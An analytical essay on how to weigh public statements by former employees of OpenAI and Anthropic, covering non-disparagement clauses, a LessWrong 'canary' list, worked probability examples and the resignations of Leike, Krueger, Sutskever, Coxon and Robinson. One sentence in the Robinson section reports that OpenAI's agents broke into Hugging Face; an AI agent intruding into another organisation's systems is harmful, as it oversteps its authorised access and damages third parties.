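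Most of the people OpenAI released seem to have said nothing critical in public. OpenAI hasn't published how many people it released, but it had about 770 employees in November 2023, so it may well have had hundreds of former employees. At least some of those who kept quiet had probably never had a serious complaint, but a count of critics can't show how many.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the release changed. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned that month. On 17 May, six days before the memo, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team, and reporters were calling former employees. A former employee might have spoken in June because she was free to, because a journalist asked, or because Leike's departure had changed her mind about the company. The exit papers were also a new reason to criticise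 OpenAI. An engineer who had been happy there might have been furious to learn from the news what the company could have done with her shares.

A difference-in-differences comparison would need a similar company where nothing changed. Anthropic doesn't qualify, since it began removing its non-disparagement terms at the start of June. Google DeepMind kept its lifetime clause, but it hadn't recently lost several well-known safety researchers, so its former staff had less reason to speak up that summer.

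A better comparison may be possible among OpenAI's former employees. If the clause kept people quiet, those who had signed it should have become more outspoken after 23 May, while those who had refused should have changed much less. Both groups read the same news and got calls from the same reporters. Accounts of events before May 2024 would be especially useful, because that month's turmoil couldn't have caused those events. But few people are known to have refused, and they were probably more critical to begin with. The memo also didn't remove every threat. When OpenAI sent it, the company hadn't promised that critics could take part in future share sales, so a former employee who kept quiet may have been content or waiting to sell.

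## How to read a public statement by a former employee

Outsiders often know a former employee's opinion of her company only from a farewell post or a resignation letter. The wording alone rarely shows whether the writer was content, but a reader can often find out what she was free to say, what she stood to lose and what she was in a position to know. Six questions cover most of this:

1. Is she bound by a non-disparagement clause, and has she said so? Such a clause can explain missing criticism. It can't explain praise, because it doesn't require any.
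2. Does she still hold equity, or need the company's permission to sell it? If most of her savings depend on the next tender offer, she may be cautious even without a clause.
3. Where does she work now? A rival may be happy for her to criticise her old employer, while a firm that wants its business may prefer her to keep quiet.
4. Did she see what she describes? "My manager cancelled the test" is testimony. "The company is reckless" is a judgement, and a reader needs to know what it rests on.
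5. What does the statement leave out? An omission matters only if she knew about the thing and was free to mention it, which is why this question comes after the others.
6. Does anyone else confirm it? A document is best, followed by a colleague who learned the same thing separately.

### A bland farewell in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people leave a company, and an outsider thinks that 400 of them (40%) have a serious concern. If a gag clause binds them all, perhaps 95% of those with a concern post a bland farewell, as do 98% of those without one. The remaining 2% criticise the company for some other reason, such as a grudge. People with a serious concern then write 380 of the 968 bland farewells, or 39%, so reading one should hardly change the outsider's view of whether its writer has a concern.

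Now suppose that nobody is bound, and only half of the worried people post a bland farewell while the other half speak up. Worried people then write 200 of the 788 bland farewells. The same post is now real evidence that its writer was content, although about one in four such writers still has a serious concern.

A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the writer is bound by a contract should arrive at an estimate of about 33%. She would learn more by finding out about the contract than by searching the post for hints.

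The least certain assumption in this example is that half of worried people speak up when they are free to. Most of the people OpenAI released from such clauses in May 2024 seem to have said nothing critical. If only a fifth of worried people spoke up when free, there would still be a 35% chance that someone who wrote a bland farewell had a concern. Being free of a clause makes someone's silence more informative only if worried people in her position tend to speak up once they are free.

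### The list of people free to criticise OpenAI

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a week after OpenAI's memo to former staff, proposed a way to find out who was still bound by non-disparagement terms. It included a public list of former employees and invited anyone free of the terms to say so and have their entry updated.

The name comes from warrant canaries. A government can order a telecommunications company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to tell anyone. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such an order, and delete it if they receive one. Customers who notice the deletion can infer that the company has received an order.

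The list of former employees works by comparison. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, her silence becomes more conspicuous. OpenAI would have trouble suing her because she hasn't said anything. One commenter pointed out that the method might not last, since a private contract may be able to require speech as well as forbid it. A company could require people in its next agreement to say they were free to speak even if they weren't, though a court might refuse to enforce a duty to lie.

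The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but found only five who had publicly reported being released from it. It also named four people who had never been bound, including Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. Others later wrote in to say they had never signed either.

Five out of 500 is 1%, but the other 99% were not necessarily still bound. Suppose OpenAI had released 400 of the 500, and 5% of those 400 announced it. Of the 480 people who announced nothing, 380 would be free, or 79%, compared with 80% of all 500. If 90% of free people announced it, only 29% of the rest would be free, and a missing declaration would be a strong warning that the person might still be bound. Absence from the list is therefore informative only if most free people take part, and hardly any did.

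Former employees whom OpenAI had released from their agreements had reasons not to say so publicly. One man who had worked there in 2017 wanted to acknowledge his release, then noticed that he still seemed to be forbidden to mention the agreement itself. He asked the human resources department for permission and got it, but thought that others might have kept quiet. The release emails also differed. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while others cancelled only the terms on criticism and on recruiting former colleagues.

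The list expressed particular concern about former staff who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluation, some of them at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. A person who has promised never to criticise OpenAI is an awkward choice to evaluate its models. But a commenter replied that such people also have reason not to criticise companies in public, because they could look partisan. Their silence would therefore be hard to interpret even if everyone knew they had made no such promise.

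Beth Barnes, then head of research at the evaluator METR, had signed the agreement, and her explanation shows that money isn't always what matters. She wrote that she couldn't recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to protect METR's independence, and would have done so sooner if OpenAI had held sales more often. But she was influenced by wanting companies to trust her to keep her word.

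Barnes still thought that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the wish to be a neutral expert, and informal penalties, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's friends on its staff. A declaration on the list wouldn't rule out any of these, because it would show only that one particular clause no longer applied.

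### Five statements

The table below illustrates these questions with statements by five former employees, showing what they reported from experience and what they judged or predicted. Three of them left OpenAI in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist and one of its founders, Jan Leike led the team on controlling future AI systems together with Sutskever, and Gretchen Krueger was a policy researcher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October.

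| Person | Reported from experience | Judged or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Nothing specific about safety | OpenAI will build human-level AI safely |
| Leike | His team struggled to get computing power | Safety had come second to products |
| Krueger | Nothing specific about safety | OpenAI should improve its decision-making, accountability and transparency |
| Coxon | Senior people express fears in private that they tone down for the press | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly |
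| Robinson | OpenAI went quickly from one launch to the next | OpenAI isn't careful enough |

### Leike and Krueger

Leike was describing his own job when he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking ..." (Fortune, 2025). He posted this within days of resigning, and departing staff had 60 days to sign the exit agreement, so he may not have signed it yet.

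Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to his team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had spread the pledge over four years, so a low figure in the first year didn't necessarily break it, but the company disbanded the team before that year was over. Altman also replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

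This is good evidence that Leike's team was short of resources. The broader claim, that safety came second to products, is harder to establish because OpenAI had other people working on safety, and a team leader who keeps losing arguments about resources will probably think the company has its priorities wrong even if it doesn't.

Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his post. Anthropic benefits if people think OpenAI is careless, so a reader might trust him less on which company is safer, though The New Yorker's figures don't depend on where he works.

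Krueger gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving. About a week later she wrote that she shared their concerns and had others, including documentation, policy enforcement, and AI's effects on inequality and the environment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists her as free of the exit terms, so those terms wouldn't explain why she gave no examples. The confidentiality terms she accepted when she joined might explain it, or she may have thought a short post was the wrong place for examples.

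Her decision to leave gives some support to Leike's complaint, because she made it before she knew that he was leaving. Her post gives weaker support, because she had read his by then. She was also one of the 12 former employees who went to court in April 2025, which suggests that her worry was more than a passing irritation.

### Sutskever's warm farewell

Sutskever announced his departure on the day Krueger gave notice. He called OpenAI's progress miraculous and said he was confident that the company would build human-level AI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Fortune noted the following January that he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

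Sutskever's post would reassure a reader who had nothing else to go on, since no clause obliged him to express confidence in anything. But six months earlier, as a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman. In 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that before the vote he had written a memo for other directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. An outsider's initial estimate for someone with that history should have been well above 40%.

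The farewell may still have been sincere. Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and had signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return, and a person can distrust an executive and still expect the company's research to turn out well. He may also have wanted to leave on good terms, since he was about to start a company that would compete with OpenAI for staff and investors. But a reader would have been wrong to conclude from the post that he had never had a serious complaint.

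A former employee can feel warmly towards colleagues without approving of what the company does. Krueger wrote affectionately about her teammates and manager in the same post in which she criticised OpenAI. Almost everyone thanks people when they leave a job, so thanks are poor evidence of contentment. A specific endorsement would be better evidence, for example if a tester who no longer held any shares wrote that she had always had enough time to finish her work.

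### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By superintelligence he meant AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

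When Coxon said "Neither company is acting responsibly," he meant that the race itself is irresponsible, though the statement could easily sound like a report of misconduct. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the next day Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. That argument is reasonable, but someone who had never worked at either company could make it from public information.

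Only an insider could have given his account of what people say in private. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had much more experience of OpenAI.

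Coxon was, on balance, speaking against his own financial interest. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic lost customers or staff. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI equity.

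The answer to the question about equity may soon change for many people, because both companies were preparing to list their shares on a stock exchange that September. A former employee who can sell her shares to anyone no longer needs the company's permission, though early holders usually have to wait some months after a listing before selling.

Coxon got unusually quick support from people who still worked at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

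That is strong evidence that senior people at Anthropic share the fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, since they had seen much of the same evidence as Coxon and talked to many of the same people. Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious company, and sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction partly to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt", and he is easier to believe because he gave up his equity. But agreement with a general warning about AI doesn't show that Anthropic's employees would feel safe revealing misconduct there.

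### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the news that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his central complaint, that OpenAI fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He thought the company had done well by trial and error, but that its errors would become more dangerous as its models became more capable.

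Robinson was in a good position to know how much time his colleagues had before a launch. Whether that time was enough is a judgement, and he made his standard fairly clear. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. Someone who thinks today's models are much less dangerous than a reactor could accept everything he reported about OpenAI and still disagree with his conclusion.

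The failure the former employee cited, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was already public. A reader can't tell from this whether he knew of anything worse. His confidentiality terms would probably have stopped him from describing an unpublished incident, so the lack of one in his essay is weak evidence that there wasn't one. He could have written that he knew of nothing worse, but hardly anyone thinks to say so.

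Readers can also compare the essay with the safety reports OpenAI published while he was there. If the reports were much more reassuring than the essay, he may have changed his mind or been unable to write what he thought at the time. In the second case, the reports would deserve less trust.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. None of this contradicts Robinson. A company that tightens its security has accepted that it could be better, and he was complaining about habits rather than a missing rule. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

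The best evidence on OpenAI's side was that, in the week of Robinson's essay, it shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company that cared only about speed would have been tempted to release it anyway. This doesn't refute Robinson, since a company can respect a test result and still give its staff too little time to design a good test. But anyone who quotes his essay as proof that OpenAI never slows down should also mention Astra.

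An outsider would also want to know whether Robinson still holds OpenAI equity. If he does, he was criticising a company that part of his savings depends on, which would make his criticism more credible.

### What critics may gain

Some former employees have personal or financial motives to criticise. A former employee may resent a manager who passed her over for promotion, or work for a rival. If she is writing a book, an alarming story will sell more copies, and if she runs a charity that campaigns on AI risk, her donors need to believe that the risk is serious. Kokotajlo, for example, now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. It would probably attract less attention and money if he decided that OpenAI had the risks under control.

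In the earlier example, 1,000 leavers were free to speak, and 200 worried people and 12 contented ones criticised the company, so 94% of the critics had a serious concern. If rewards for criticism led 20% of the contented people to criticise, instead of 2%, there would be 120 insincere critics, and only 62.5% of all critics would have a serious concern. That is still well above the outsider's starting estimate of 40%.

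These percentages measure sincerity, not accuracy. A sincere critic may have misunderstood a test result, and one who wants to damage his old boss may still have an authentic email. A critic's motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but not to ignore the evidence he provides.

The same standard should apply to people who defend a company. Anyone who discounts Leike because he went to Anthropic should also discount an engineer who praises OpenAI while holding $2 million of its shares. The engineer's motive is easier to overlook because employees don't have to disclose their shares when they post about enjoying their jobs.

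Commitment to a cause is the hardest motive to allow for, because the person may have taken up the cause because of what they saw at work. Coxon wants governments or companies to slow AI development. That view is part of his testimony if he reached it by working on the models, but his resignation reveals less about Anthropic if he already held it before joining any AI company. One clue is whether a critic distinguishes between companies. Someone who thinks all frontier AI development is reckless will say so about any employer, so the criticism doesn't help a reader compare them. Coxon condemned both of his employers, but his reasons differed, which makes his criticism more useful for comparing the two.

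An employee's decision to leave can itself be evidence. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, discussed Leike, Kokotajlo and another OpenAI employee, Cullen O'Keefe. It argued that if they honestly thought AI was so dangerous, they would leave, and give up perhaps their best chance to do something about it, only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. The article also considered that they might not be honest, or that OpenAI might have had good reasons to need less of this work.

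Resigning from work one considers vital is some evidence of a complaint, since people seldom give up such work for no reason. But it isn't proof, because people also leave when they are exhausted, have fallen out with someone, or can afford to stop working. Some also continue the work elsewhere. Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, so his leaving OpenAI was closer to changing laboratories than to giving up the work.

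### Whether worried employees should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a title that sums up his advice to staff. People usually reply that staff have more influence if they stay, and many of Gladstone AI's interviewees had been reluctant to go public for the same reason. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason similarly about the company as a whole, and think they have to build the technology because others would do it less responsibly.

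Outsiders can't easily check an employee's claim that she stays for the influence, and the claim is convenient for her because she keeps her salary and shares. But it is sometimes correct. Shane Jones still worked at Microsoft after he complained about its image generator, and Microsoft changed some of the product's safety features. An employee could make her claim more credible by naming a decision she changed, if her contract lets her.

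Departures change who is left to speak. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. If the most worried people were the most likely to leave, an outsider who then heard fewer complaints from those who stayed might wrongly think that the company had improved.

Former employees can probably speak more freely, so for a while the public may hear more criticism. However, they can only describe what happened before they left. Robinson can explain how OpenAI prepared its launches up to the autumn of 2026, but by 2028 he will know little more about its latest model than any other careful reader.

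Former employees also need current employees to back them up. Hubinger's reply to Coxon carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic and could be expected to know whether the company had a plan. If everyone who shared Coxon's worries had already resigned, only people who disagreed with him could have confirmed or denied what he wrote.
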